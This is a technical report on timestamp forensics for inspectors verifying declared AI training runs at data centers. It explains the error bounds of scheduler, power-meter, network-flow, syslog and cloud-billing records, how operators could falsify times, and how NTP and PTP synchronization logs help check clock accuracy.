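# Clock and timestamp forensics across data-center record systems

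## What a timestamp records and why inspectors compare them

Timestamp forensics is the study of whether the times in a set of records are true. Investigators of computer crime use it to put events from several machines in order. It would also be useful under an international agreement restricting AI research, because someone would have to check what a data center's chips did and when. In this report, the operator runs the data center and produces most of its records, and the inspector comes from outside and checks them.

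Suppose an operator declares that a training job ran on 512 AI chips from 09:00 to 14:10, and an inspector has four records to check this against. The log of the job scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, gives the job's start and end times. A power trace lists a meter's readings of the electricity the machines drew. Network flow records show which machines exchanged data, how much and when. A cloud bill lists the hours of machine use charged to a customer. If the declaration is true, all four should fit on one timeline, with the power rising near 09:00 and falling near 14:10. If the power stays high until 14:40, the operator needs to explain the extra 30 minutes. But the records take their times from different clocks, so the inspector first has to know how much those times could differ through ordinary clock error.

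### Why agreements on AI depend on true times

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) argues that states may pass up agreements they would otherwise want if they cannot check each other's compliance. For rules on AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the checking into two jobs. The inspector must confirm that the declared uses of AI chips obey the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

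Compute accounting serves the second purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a process in which the data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, the inspector verifies the registry, and the data center then shows that too few chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) remain for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring total chip-hours with electricity meters on the units that power each server, and note that the industry already bills by the chip-hour.

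They give three ways to compare the declared work with that total, and each involves time. The first credits a declared job with only the chip-hours an efficient run would have needed. The second adds up power over a stated period and uses the sum to estimate how many operations were performed. The third looks for the pattern of power or network traffic that a declared job should produce, so the inspector must know which part of the trace belongs to which job.

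Under one draft treaty, a half-hour difference in when a job ended could determine whether it needed approval. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) and to require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Inspectors would measure power, heat and network traffic, receive the operator's declarations of its workloads, and have some of those workloads rerun. The researchers estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working in 8-bit precision at half their peak speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, or about 2,800 chip-hours. If the job in the example ran on H100s under the same conditions, it used 512 × 5.17 = 2,645 chip-hours and needed no approval. If it actually ended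 at 14:40, it used about 2,900 chip-hours and needed approval.

An operator might also overstate how long a job took. Recording a legitimate three-hour job as five hours and ten minutes would free about 1,100 chip-hours for undeclared work, so the first of the three methods gives credit only for efficient running.

Researchers have begun to build and test instruments that an inspector could own. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a current probe on a single chip to detect training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds of its start. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would take a timestamped cryptographic fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data center, so that an inspector could later test declared workloads against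 it. Both instruments would make it more important to compare clocks, because an alarm accurate to three seconds is hard to match with a scheduler entry that may be off by a minute.

### The terms for clocks and their errors

Comparing times from different clocks requires a common scale, usually Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the only scale currently recommended as an international reference. UTC runs at the rate of atomic time, and since 1972 timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds to keep it close to time as measured by the Earth's rotation. Xinhua's *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* (罗, 2026) reports that the General Conference on Weights and Measures voted on 15 October 2026 to end this practice from 20 May 2027. UTC and Earth-rotation time may then drift apart by as much as 3,600 seconds. Euronews' *World time to drop the leap second from May 2027* (2026) gives risks to computer systems as one reason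 for the vote. The change will remove one small source of disagreement between records made after that date, but time zones will still cause much larger ones. For example, a bill in UTC and a scheduler log in local time can differ by hours even if both clocks are correct.

The *offset* of a clock is its difference from a reference clock at one moment. A clock that shows 09:00:03 when UTC is 09:00:00 has an offset of 3 seconds. *Drift* is the rate at which the offset grows, and engineers give it in parts per million (ppm). A clock that drifts at 10 ppm gains or loses 0.864 seconds a day, or about 26 seconds a month if nothing corrects it.

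Many sources use the word "skew", but its meaning varies. *Incident-response without NTP*, a SANS Internet Storm Center guide for people investigating break-ins, uses "clock skew" to mean the offset, or distance from official time. In other sources, particularly work on network measurement, "skew" often means the drift. An inspector therefore can't interpret a skew of "10" without knowing its unit.

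*Resolution* is the smallest difference in time that a record can show. If a program rounds every time down to the minute, it logs an event at 09:00:59 as 09:00, and two events within that minute get the same timestamp.

The *error bound* of a source is the largest difference from true time that its timestamps can have without falsification, counting clock error, rounding and recording delay together. For example, a scheduler's clock may be off by up to half a second, its timestamps may drop fractions of a second, and it may write an entry half a second after the event. Its error bound is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 seconds. The error bound of a power meter or a bill may be much larger, because recording delays differ between sources.

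Durations are usually more accurate than times of day. If one clock supplied both the 09:00 and the 14:10, a constant offset cancels out when the inspector subtracts one from the other, and a drift of 10 ppm adds only 0.19 seconds over the job. The scheduler's record may therefore give a nearly exact duration even if its start and end times are off by hours. This fails if a person or program reset the clock between the two entries.

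### Four things a time can mean

Even a perfectly accurate clock doesn't establish what its reading refers to. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of software that detects break-ins from a computer's own activity records, distinguishes four notions that people tend to confuse.

Event time is when an action occurred, according to the clock of the sensor that captured it. The scheduler's 09:00 is meant as an event time. Observation time is when the record of the action reached the system that collects or analyzes it. If a central log server received the scheduler's entry at 09:04, both times can be correct, since a busy network may have delayed the entry. An inspector who mistakes 09:04 for the start of the job will wrongly conclude that the scheduler's record contradicts the power trace.

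File metadata times are the times a computer stores about the file itself, such as when someone created, last opened or last modified it. A scheduler's log for one day might have a modification time three weeks later, perhaps because someone edited an entry or copied the file to another disk. Each of these times has its own rules for updating, and ordinary tools can rewrite them.

The fourth notion, causal order, does not depend on clocks. One event must precede another if the second depends on the first. For example, a program has to start before it can act, and the job cannot send out results that it has not yet computed. Causal order helps most where clocks are poor, but it covers only recorded dependencies. If the operator loses or deletes the record that links two events, the inspector has to go back to comparing times. Close timing is also weak evidence that one event led to another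 because, as Heinzl and Nissl point out, background tasks within a single machine can put a long gap between a cause and its effect.

### When two timestamps prove an order

Heinzl and Nissl's rule is that timestamps from two different clocks prove which event came first only if they differ by more than the sum of their error bounds. Each timestamp stands for a range of possible times. If the scheduler's error bound is 2 seconds, an entry of 09:00:00 means that the job started between 08:59:58 and 09:00:02. The order is certain only when the two ranges don't overlap.

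Let the power meter have an error bound of 60 seconds, so that the sum is 62 seconds, and let the scheduler entry for the start of the job be 09:00:00:

- The meter shows the power rising at 08:59:15. The difference is 45 seconds, less than 62, and either event may have come first.
- The meter shows the power rising at 08:57:30. The difference is 150 seconds, more than 62, and the power rose before the recorded start.

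In the second case the inspector has proved only the order of events. The chips may have been warming up or finishing someone else's job. If the operator says the machines were idle until the job began, that contradicts the records, and at least one of the operator's statement, a timestamp or an error bound is wrong.

The error bound deserves as much scrutiny as the timestamps, because a bound set too low will make genuine records appear to contradict each other, and one set too high can hide a false time. An operator who supplies both the records and the figures for their accuracy has an incentive to understate how accurate the clocks are.

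### What the forger may control

Inspectors can use the arithmetic in the intrusion-detection literature, but many of its methods assume that nobody has tampered with the evidence. Heinzl and Nissl audited the assumptions of 38 papers on recent detectors and found that 28 treated the captured or stored evidence as trustworthy or left its manipulation out of scope. That is often reasonable for a company defending its own machines against an intruder, but inspectors cannot assume it in a treaty inspection, because the suspect keeps the logs.

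An inspector therefore has to say what a forger could have touched. Heinzl and Nissl list four capabilities over evidence, which overlap and do not form a strict ranking:

| Capability | In the example |
|---|---|
| Changing file metadata only | The operator gives the edited scheduler log an older modification date |
| Deleting or delaying individual records | The flow records for 14:10 to 14:40 never reach the inspector |
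| Controlling one logger or host | The operator writes whatever it likes in the scheduler log, but cannot touch the meter |
| Controlling all sensors | Scheduler, meter, network devices and billing system all produce what the operator wants |

Comparison works best in the third row. A forger who controls only the scheduler must invent times that fit a power trace and flow records he cannot change. In the fourth row, records alone cannot establish that an event occurred if no sensor outside the forger's control observed it, because a forged sequence of times can be perfectly consistent. This is the strongest argument for instruments like Kimpson's probe, which the operator in his test could not touch. A single independent sensor takes the operator out of the fourth row, at least for whatever it measures.

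A forger with any of these capabilities can falsify a time in three ways. He can set the clock wrong, so that unaltered software stamps real events with the wrong time. He can leave the clock alone and write a false time when the record is made. Or he can change a true time later. All three methods can be used for *backdating*, which means giving a record an earlier time than that of the event it describes.

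A wrong clock, a false time entered when a record is created, and a later change to the record leave different traces. A wrong clock affects everything the machine records while the clock is wrong, including entries the forger never thought about. *The Reliability Of Clocks As Digital Evidence Under Low Voltage Conditions* (Sandvik, 2018) describes a Norwegian court case in which the numbering of entries in a phone's database showed that its clock had gone back 24 hours at a time important to the investigation. A false time entered at creation affects one record, and the forger must make it agree with the neighboring ones. A later change may conflict with older copies, or with a separate log of who altered the file, if the operator could not alter those as well.

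A variant of the first route matters more at a data center than on a phone. Machines on one site commonly take their time from a shared source, so someone who tampers with that source, or with the messages it sends, can move many clocks without breaking into any of the machines. If every clock moves by the same amount, called a *common shift*, the records still agree with one another even though all their times are false. Inspectors can then detect the shift only by using a clock or an event from outside the site.

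### Clocks that are wrong for innocent reasons

Most wrong timestamps can be explained without tampering. *A correlation method for establishing provenance of timestamps in digital evidence* (2006) lists clock error and local time zones, along with tampering, among the things that mislead investigators, and reports that real clocks deviate from the behavior people assume. A court case led Sandvik to study how clocks behave at low voltage, which could cause a jump that looks like tampering.

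*A brief study of time* (Buchholz and Tjaden, 2007), the first large survey of clock errors, regularly sampled the clocks of more than 8,000 web servers for over six months. Only about 74% were within 10 seconds of UTC. The rest behaved in many different ways, some of which fitted no existing model of how clocks go wrong.

Those servers belonged to many owners, few of whom had reason to care about a ten-second error, and a data center under inspection ought to do much better today. Still, an inspector who had treated any offset above 10 seconds as a sign of forgery would have accused the owners of about one server in four, which is a useful warning against setting the threshold too low.

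## What the timestamps of schedulers, meters, network devices and bills mean

To set a fair error bound for a record, an inspector needs to know what event it marks, which clock supplied the time, how finely the software recorded it, how long the record took to appear and who could have changed it. The clock is often the smallest source of error. *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that clocks stayed synchronized to within half a microsecond in three AI clusters of 512 to 2,048 machines each. A power reading from such a machine may still reflect what the chip was doing a second earlier, and a bill may date the same work only to within an hour.

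### Job schedulers

Slurm is an open-source scheduler that many research clusters use, and the company SchedMD maintains it. The manual for its reporting command, SchedMD's *sacct*, lists four times for each job:

- *Submit* is when a user handed in the job.
- *Eligible* is when the job became free to run, for example because a job it depended on had finished.
- *Start* is when the job began.
- *End* is when it terminated.

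Slurm's central program, the controller, handles all four events, so their timestamps normally come from one clock. The command prints them to the whole second and, by default, without a time zone. The missing zone can cause large errors. In a public dataset from the MIT Supercloud cluster, *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) found scheduler times in UTC and chip power readings in US Eastern time.

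A job's start time marks an administrative event, and the chips may begin heavy work noticeably later. SchedMD's *Job State Codes* describes a "configuring" state in which a job holds its machines but is waiting for them to boot or finish a set-up script. By default, according to SchedMD, a sleeping machine has 60 seconds to become available, and the set-up script that runs just before the first task has no time limit. A power trace that rises a minute after the recorded start is therefore no cause for suspicion on a cluster that puts idle machines to sleep.

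A job's machines may also stay busy for a while after its recorded end, because Slurm counts clean-up as happening after the job has finished. When a user cancels a job or it reaches its time limit, the controller tells a program on each machine to stop it. According to SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide*, that program asks the job's tasks to stop, waits a set time (30 seconds by default), kills any that remain, runs a clean-up script and reports back.

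An inspector can better estimate when the computation ran by asking for the records of the job's *steps*. Slurm keeps a separate step record for each program that a job launches through Slurm. If a job spends 20 minutes copying data before it starts to train a model, the training program may have its own step with its own start time.

If Slurm puts an interrupted job back in the queue, it resets the submit time, and the reporting command by default shows only the latest run. If a job ran for four hours on 512 chips, failed, and then ran again for five hours and ten minutes, the default output would omit the first 2,048 chip-hours. Inspectors should ask for duplicate records, which the command can include as an option. They should also check the field for suspended time, because Slurm can pause a job and release its processors to another job between the recorded start and end.

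#### The accounting database

Slurm can write its job records to a text file, but larger sites usually send them through an intermediate program to a database. According to SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits*, if that program stops responding, the controller queues the records and sends them when the program returns, so they reach the database late. If the outage lasts long enough to fill the queue, Slurm starts dropping records, so a missing job isn't proof of deletion. Administrators can also set the database to purge old jobs, with or without archiving them first.

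SchedMD's *sacctmgr* lists the job fields that an administrator can edit with Slurm's own administration tool, such as comments and exit codes, and none of them is a time. The exception is a repair function for "runaway" jobs, which are jobs that the database still lists although the cluster has lost track of them. The function sets the end of each such job to the latest of its submit, eligible and start times. If it repaired the 512-chip job from the earlier example, the end would move from 14:10 to 09:00 and 2,645 chip-hours would disappear from the accounts. An honest administrator could do this in a routine clean-up, so an inspector who finds a job with identical start and end times should check the power trace for those machines before drawing conclusions.

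The tool's limits do not apply to changes made outside it. Under SchedMD's set-up instructions, Slurm's database account has full rights over its tables, so anyone with that account's password can rewrite a start time directly. Such a change would not appear in the tool's list of transactions. The tool can also load archived records back from ordinary files, which someone could have edited in the meantime. The text file is no safer, since the machine's administrator can read and write it.

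The same questions arise with PBS Pro, the scheduler on Polaris, a 560-machine supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (Cornelius, Cross and colleagues, 2025) combined a year of Polaris job records with chip readings taken every five seconds. The scheduler's machine records the job times. The chip readings contain a time and a machine name but no job number, so the researchers had to match each reading to a job by time. With data of this kind, a false start time can assign one job's electricity to another. Polaris sends both sets of records to storage outside the supercomputer, so a forger would also need access to that storage to change the copies there.

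### Power readings from chips and servers

A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training, measures its own power, but the timestamp on a reading usually comes from the program that requested the reading. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three stages that run independently: the sensor takes a measurement, the operating system publishes it, and a monitoring program reads the published value. If the program reads again before the next update, it gets the old value with a new timestamp.

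Researchers tested the delays in power readings on two systems with AMD chips, the Frontier supercomputer and a smaller cluster called Portage, by switching the chips between full load and idle every second. On Frontier, the chip's reported power is a running average over a period that AMD does not document. It took a few seconds to show the full rise, so it could not track a one-second cycle. On Portage's newer chips, the rise took about half a second. Separate sensors on the server boards updated every 100 milliseconds.

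They fix this by using the chip's energy counter, a running total that updates every millisecond. Subtracting one total from the next and dividing by the time between them gives the power in that interval, with no averaging. On both systems, the calculated power followed the start and end of the work much more closely than the reported power did.

When only averaged power is available, McDaniel and colleagues define a window in which readings can be trusted. If an activity runs from *s* to *e*, and the sensor takes *d* seconds to react, *r* seconds to rise and *f* seconds to fall, the window runs from *s + d + r* to *e − d − f*. Readings outside it mix the activity's power with that of whatever came before or after. Losing a few seconds at either end hardly matters for a five-hour job, but an activity shorter than *2d + r + f* has no window, and its true power level may never appear in the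 record.

Nvidia's chips behave similarly, though the details depend on the model and the software. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) describes the standard power reading as an average over one second and uses the energy counter instead. The reading updates more often than once a second. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found an update about every 20 milliseconds on the V100 and every 101 milliseconds on its successor, the A100. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), Nvidia added a reading of instantaneous power in a May 2023 driver update. An inspector should therefore ask which field the operator saved and which chip and driver produced it.

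The operator's choice of polling interval often matters more than the sensor. NVIDIA's monitoring tool lets its operator set the interval, and *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) gives one second as the minimum for its continuous monitoring mode. The same study found that polling every 30 seconds instead of every second changed its estimate of chip efficiency by less than 0.22 percentage points. An operator that only wants to know how well its chips are used therefore has a good commercial reason to keep coarse records, so coarse records alone are not a sign of concealment.

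Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that monitors power, temperature and fans even while the main machine is off. Its records can carry times from two different clocks, which are easy to confuse. When a monitoring program reads power from the controller, the timestamp normally comes from the machine running the program. The controller also keeps its own log of events, such as a power supply failing, and stamps those from its own clock. Under IPMI, the common standard for these controllers, log timestamps have a resolution of one second. Until something sets the controller's clock, the log may contain only the number of seconds since the controller started, which software that doesn't check for this will display as a date in 1970.

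The operator can usually write to all these records. A chip's sensor may be hard for its owner to alter, but its readings pass through the operator's drivers, monitoring program and database before an inspector sees them.

### Rack power units and utility meters

A rack power unit distributes electricity to the servers in one cabinet and measures the power at each socket. Because it sits outside the servers, a forger who controls only the servers cannot change what it measures. It typically returns a reading without a timestamp when queried over the network, and the collecting program adds one. If the program requests a reading every 30 seconds and receives a low one at 09:00:00 and a high one at 09:00:30, the power may have risen at any moment in between.

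The utility's meter measures the whole site or one of its supply lines. It typically records the energy used in fixed intervals, often 15 minutes, and timestamps each reading using its own clock or one the utility controls. The operator may not see the readings until the next day. Some systems label an interval by its start and others by its end, so a reading marked 14:15 may cover 14:00 to 14:15 or 14:15 to 14:30. The utility's copy is valuable because it is one of the few records here that the operator does not normally write.

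A single change in load can sometimes be placed more precisely than the interval suggests. If a site draws *P₀* without a job and *P₁* with it, and the average over an interval of length *T* is *A*, then the job ran for

*T × (A − P₀) / (P₁ − P₀)*

of that interval. Let the example job raise the site's power from 2,000 to 2,400 kilowatts. If it ended at 14:10, the average from 14:00 to 14:15 would be 2,267 kilowatts. If it ended at 14:40, the average would be 2,400.

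The method works only if the rest of the load is steady. An unexplained change of 40 kilowatts would move the estimated end by a minute and a half, and cooling alone can vary by more than that over longer periods. At the data center in Trieste described below, cooling and power delivery added 25% to 60% to the equipment's power use over one month, depending partly on the weather. At those rates, a site whose equipment drew a constant 1,600 kilowatts would use between 2,000 and 2,560 kilowatts in total, a larger difference than the whole job makes.

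### A month of records from Trieste

*Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato, 2026) presents a dataset in which some of these delays are visible. The dataset covers 28 days of normal operation at the Orfeo data center in Trieste, Italy, which has about 70 machines for scientific computing, storage and cloud services. A program on each machine read that machine's counters and sensors once a second and stamped each reading from the system clock, which the site synchronizes over the network. Separate programs read the rack power units and the facility's electricity meters every 30 seconds, because these devices responded too slowly to be polled reliably more often.

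The Trieste dataset contains more than 24 billion rows in 11 tables, along with Slurm's job records and the billing records of a language-model service. Few sites keep such data. Pasianotto and colleagues note that ordinary monitoring systems tolerate gaps and thin out old data, so a record's error bound may be wider a year later than on the day the record was made. In Trieste they kept every sample, and the machines stored readings locally whenever the database was unreachable.

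To check the alignment of the tables, they calculated how far each timestamp lay from the nearest whole second:

| Reading | Median distance from the whole second |
|---|---|
| Memory use | 1 ms |
| Processor use | 2 ms |
| Network traffic | 2 ms |
| Disk activity | 5 ms |
| InfiniBand traffic | 8 ms |
| Facility electricity meters | 25 ms |
| Server power | 130 ms |
| Server temperatures, fans and voltages | 236 ms |
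| Processor frequency and power | 249 ms |
| Rack power | 353 ms |
| GPU power and use | 0 ms |

Pasianotto and colleagues attribute the larger distances to the time slow sources take to answer a query, not to clock error. This is convincing for server power because the same machine's clock stamps both processor use and server power, so a fault in it would have shifted both.

However, these distances from the nearest whole second cannot serve as error bounds. No time is more than 500 milliseconds from a whole second, so a delay of 1.13 seconds would look the same as one of 0.13, and a clock that was wrong by exactly three seconds would show no distance. In the processor frequency and power readings, for example, a quarter of the distances were below 124 milliseconds, half below 249 and three quarters below 374. Times scattered at random would give 125, 250 and 375, so these readings probably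 had no fixed position within the second.

The zero for GPUs is also misleading. All 54 million rows had a distance of exactly zero, almost certainly because software rounded the times to whole seconds. The GPU times had lost more detail than any of the others, although the table makes them look the most accurate.

A second check looked for missing data by counting the rows in each second. Most tables had a nearly constant count, but the GPU table's count varied, with a median of 24 and quartiles of 16 and 32. These are all multiples of eight, the number of GPUs in each of the site's larger GPU machines, so whole machines were probably starting and stopping their reports. There may be a simple explanation, such as maintenance, but an inspector would need to hear it, because a machine that sends no readings could be doing undeclared work.

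Pasianotto and colleagues conclude that users can safely match all the tables by whole seconds, with a two-second window for the slower sources. That is reasonable for studying energy use at a site where nobody disputes the clocks, but an inspector also has to allow for clock error and the 30 seconds between readings of the rack units and facility meters.

### Network flow records

A network flow is a series of packets with the same source, destination and type of traffic. Routers and switches summarize each flow in a record that gives the times of its first and last packets and the amount of data it carried. NetFlow, which Cisco developed, and its successor IPFIX are the common formats.

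In NetFlow version 9, which RFC 3954 describes, the times inside a flow record are not times of day. They are the number of milliseconds since the device started, known as its uptime. The message that carries the record also gives the device's uptime and its time of day at the moment of sending. A collector then calculates

*flow start = time of sending − (uptime at sending − uptime at first packet)*.

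Suppose a device sent a message at 09:30:02, when its uptime was 864,002,000 milliseconds, and it had recorded the flow's first packet at an uptime of 862,200,000 milliseconds. The difference is 1,802 seconds, or 30 minutes and 2 seconds, so the flow started at 09:00:00.

A flow's calculated time of day therefore depends on the device's clock when it sent the message, not when the traffic passed. If someone corrected the clock at 09:15, a flow that started before then but was reported afterward would get a start time based on the corrected clock. Its length would stay the same because it is calculated from uptime alone. The message header gives the time of day in whole seconds, so rounding can shift the calculated time by up to a second. The uptime counter returns to zero after 49.7 days, and software that ignores this can misplace a flow by that amount. IPFIX allows devices to use the same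 uptime method or record absolute times, so the inspector has to find out which fields the device used.

Flow records appear after a delay, and long flows appear in pieces. By default, Cisco devices usually close a record after 15 seconds without traffic, or after 30 minutes if the traffic continues. A connection that carried data continuously from 09:00 to 14:10 would produce ten records of 30 minutes and one of ten minutes. An inspector who read only the first record would conclude that the transfer ended at 09:30. To find the true end, the inspector has to join records with the same addresses and adjoining times.

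Many devices send flow records without resending lost messages, so gaps can occur without tampering. The devices number their messages, which helps the inspector tell a lost message from a quiet network. A device's administrator can change its clock and settings, and whoever runs the collector can change the stored records. At most data centers, both work for the operator.

Flow records may also omit the most important traffic. Chips in a training job often exchange data over InfiniBand, a separate type of fast network that does not produce NetFlow records. In a storage test at Trieste, all the data traveled over InfiniBand. The site recorded it by reading a running total at each network port every second. These readings show how much data passed each second but not which job sent it.

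### Device logs

Switches, routers and servers also write short messages about events such as a link failing or an administrator logging in. Most use a format called syslog, which has an old and a new version.

The old syslog format, documented in RFC 3164, gives the month, day and time to the second in the device's local time, such as "Nov 3 01:30:00". It has no year or time zone, so the inspector has to get the zone from the device's settings and the year from neighboring records. Where clocks go back an hour in autumn, the same local time occurs twice in one night, and only the order of the messages can show which occurrence a record refers to. If a message arrives without a valid time, a server that forwards it may insert its own time, and the timestamp then marks when the message reached that server.

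The newer syslog format, RFC 5424, includes the year and the offset from UTC, and can give fractions of a second down to a microsecond. A device may also report whether it synchronized its clock with a reliable source and how many microseconds the clock might be off. Few records include even part of their own error bound. But the device supplies that figure, so a forger who controls the device can set it to any value.

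Both forms give the time when the device generates the message, no matter how late the message reaches a central log server. If the device's administrator has no access to that server, the server's copies limit what the administrator can change later.

### Cloud bills and audit logs

Detailed billing reports from Amazon Web Services (AWS) have hourly, daily or monthly lines, each with a start and end time in UTC. These times usually mark the start and end of the hour, day or month billed, not when the machine started or stopped. AWS updates the report at least once a day and may revise it until it closes the month's accounts.

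The quantity on a billing line can be more informative than its times. Suppose the example job's 512 chips are in 64 rented servers, which the customer returns as soon as the job ends. The line for 14:00 to 15:00 shows 10.7 server-hours if the job ends at 14:10 and 42.7 if it ends at 14:40, so the inspector can distinguish the two even though the line covers the same hour in both cases. But the quantity doesn't show when in that hour the servers were used, and a daily line leaves the time even less certain. The quantity also doesn't prove that the chips did any work, because a customer may keep idle machines or pay in advance for reserved ones.

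Bills for other services may be much more detailed. The Trieste language-model service recorded the time of every request, the model used and the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Such records could show that chips were serving users at a minute when the operator had declared them idle.

Audit logs record the commands that customers give to the provider, such as a request to start 64 servers. In AWS CloudTrail, the event time marks when the provider completed the request, according to the clock of the AWS machine that handled it. AWS says that logs arrive about five minutes later on average, but doesn't guarantee this. An inspector has to add that delay to the error bound only when working from the log file's arrival time instead of the event time. The servers still need time to boot after the request.

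If the operator rents its machines, the provider is an outside party whose copy of these records the operator cannot easily alter. If the operator is itself the cloud provider, it writes the bills and audit logs, so the copies that customers already hold are better evidence.

### Typical error bounds

The table below gives starting values for later calculations. Each value is the sum of clock error, rounding or polling interval, and delay, as in the two-second example for the scheduler. Every value except the utility meter's is based on a clock within half a second of UTC, so an unsynchronized device needs a larger value.

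Several entries are allowances that an inspector should replace with measurements from the site. They include the one-second delay for server and rack power, which the Trieste figures cannot confirm, and the 60 seconds for the utility meter's clock. The GPU rows are based on Nvidia's one-second average and times rounded to the second, and Frontier's older AMD chips would need a few seconds more. The 62 seconds for the start of computation holds only if machines wake within Slurm's default limit and no long set-up script runs. For syslog, the inspector must already know the year and time zone.

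Whether two records contradict each other can depend on which source is used. In the earlier example, power rose 45 seconds before the recorded start of the job, but the meter's error bound was 60 seconds, so the order could not be determined. With a rack unit polled every 30 seconds, the two error bounds would add up to 2 + 31.5 = 33.5 seconds. The 45-second gap is larger than that, so it would prove that the power rose first.

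| Record and the event it dates | Clock error (s) | Rounding or interval (s) | Delay (s) | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm start or end: the scheduler's action | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 s |
| Slurm start: the first computation | 0.5 | 1 | 60.5 | 62 s |
| GPU power, read every second: a change in load | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 s |
| GPU power, read every 5 seconds: a change in load | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 7.5 s |
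| Server power, read every second: a change in load | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 s |
| Rack unit or facility meter, read every 30 seconds: a change in load | 0.5 | 30 | 1 | 31.5 s |
| Utility meter, 15-minute intervals: a change in load | 60 | 900 | 0 | 16 min |
| NetFlow version 9: first or last packet in a record | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 s |
| Old syslog: an event on the device | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 s |
| New syslog with fractions of a second: an event on the device | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 s |
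| Cloud audit log, event time: a completed request | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 s |
| Cloud bill, hourly line: use of a machine | 0.5 | 3,600 | 0 | about 1 h |
| Cloud bill, daily line: use of a machine | 0.5 | 86,400 | 0 | about 24 h |

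## How clocks are kept in step and what synchronization logs reveal

Nearly all the error bounds in the table above assume a clock within half a second of UTC. An inspector can often check that assumption in the machine's *synchronization log*. A computer keeps good time by repeatedly comparing its clock with a better one, and the program that makes the comparison can log the offsets it measured, the drift it corrected and any sudden changes it made to the clock. The log also helps an inspector judge the accuracy of every other timestamp from the same machine.

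### How the Network Time Protocol measures an offset

Most computers get their time through the Network Time Protocol (NTP), whose current version Mills (2010), in *Network Time Protocol Version 4*, specifies. A machine that needs the time, the client, exchanges two short messages with a time server:

1. The client sends a request at T1, according to its own clock.
2. The server receives the request at T2, according to the server's clock.
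3. The server sends a reply at T3, again by its own clock.
4. The client receives the reply at T4, by the client's clock.

The client then calculates

*offset = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2*

*delay = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2)*.

The delay is the time the two messages spent traveling, since it leaves out the time the server took to answer.

Suppose the four times are 100.000, 100.062, 100.063 and 100.025 seconds. The offset is (0.062 + 0.038) / 2 = 0.050 seconds, and the delay is 0.025 − 0.001 = 0.024 seconds. The server's clock is about 50 milliseconds ahead of the client's. NTP's sign convention is the reverse of the one used so far, so a positive NTP offset means the client's clock is slow.

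The estimate is exact only if both messages took equally long. T2 − T1 is the true offset plus the outward travel time, and T3 − T4 is the true offset minus the return time. The true offset is 62 − 24 = 38 milliseconds if the outward message took all 24 milliseconds of the delay, and 38 + 24 = 62 milliseconds if the return message did. Neither message can arrive before it leaves, so the true offset must lie between those two values, within half the delay of the estimate. If the server's clock is right, the client can state its offset as 50 milliseconds, give or take 12, however congested the network was.

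The server may have taken the time from another server. NTP records the number of links in this chain as the stratum, which is 1 for a machine with a reference clock attached, 2 for its clients, and so on. Each server sends its clients the total delay between it and the reference clock, along with its total *dispersion*, an allowance for errors other than travel time. Under Mills's specification, the greatest possible error is the total dispersion plus half the total delay. An inspector can use this figure instead of the half-second allowance for the clock's share of a record's error bound.

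The figure also depends on how much clock drift the software allows for between measurements. Mills gives 15 ppm as typical, which adds 1.3 seconds for each day without contact. Chrony, a widely used NTP program for Linux, uses 1 ppm by default, which on its own would add less than a tenth of a second a day. Inspectors should therefore ask for the program's settings along with its log.

A client with several time servers can compare them and discard the ones that disagree with the rest, which Mills calls "falsetickers". This protects only clients that have enough servers to compare, and by default chrony will correct a clock using only one server.

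### Precision Time Protocol and satellite receivers

NTP is usually accurate to within milliseconds over the internet and can be much more accurate inside a data center. Meta reported in 2020 that a new NTP service had improved the accuracy of its clocks from 10 milliseconds to 100 microseconds. Sites that need greater accuracy use the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), defined in the IEEE 1588 standard.

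PTP also uses four timestamps. The reference clock sends a message and reports when it left, and the receiving machine records when it arrived. The machine then sends a message back, recording when it left, and the reference clock replies with the time that message arrived. PTP uses the same arithmetic as NTP and also assumes that travel times are equal in both directions. Its accuracy comes from hardware. Network cards timestamp each message as it enters or leaves the cable, which keeps software delays out of the measurement, and switches built for PTP report how long they held a message so that the receiver can subtract that time.

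The card's clock is separate from the system clock that stamps job records, and on Linux a second program usually copies the time from one to the other. If that program fails, the PTP log may look perfect while the job records are wrong, so the inspector needs the logs of both. PTP normally uses atomic time without leap seconds, which has been 37 seconds ahead of UTC since 2017. GPS time is 18 seconds ahead of UTC. A constant difference of exactly 37 or 18 seconds between two records most likely means that someone misconfigured the conversion.

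Both systems often ultimately get their time from a satellite receiver. The US government's 2020 performance standard for the civil GPS signal specifies time within 30 nanoseconds of UTC, as kept by the US Naval Observatory, 95% of the time. The International Telecommunication Union's standard for receivers that supply time to telephone networks, G.8272, allows an error of 100 nanoseconds. Some of that accuracy reaches ordinary machines. Since 2023, Amazon has offered clocks within microseconds of UTC on some of its rented servers.

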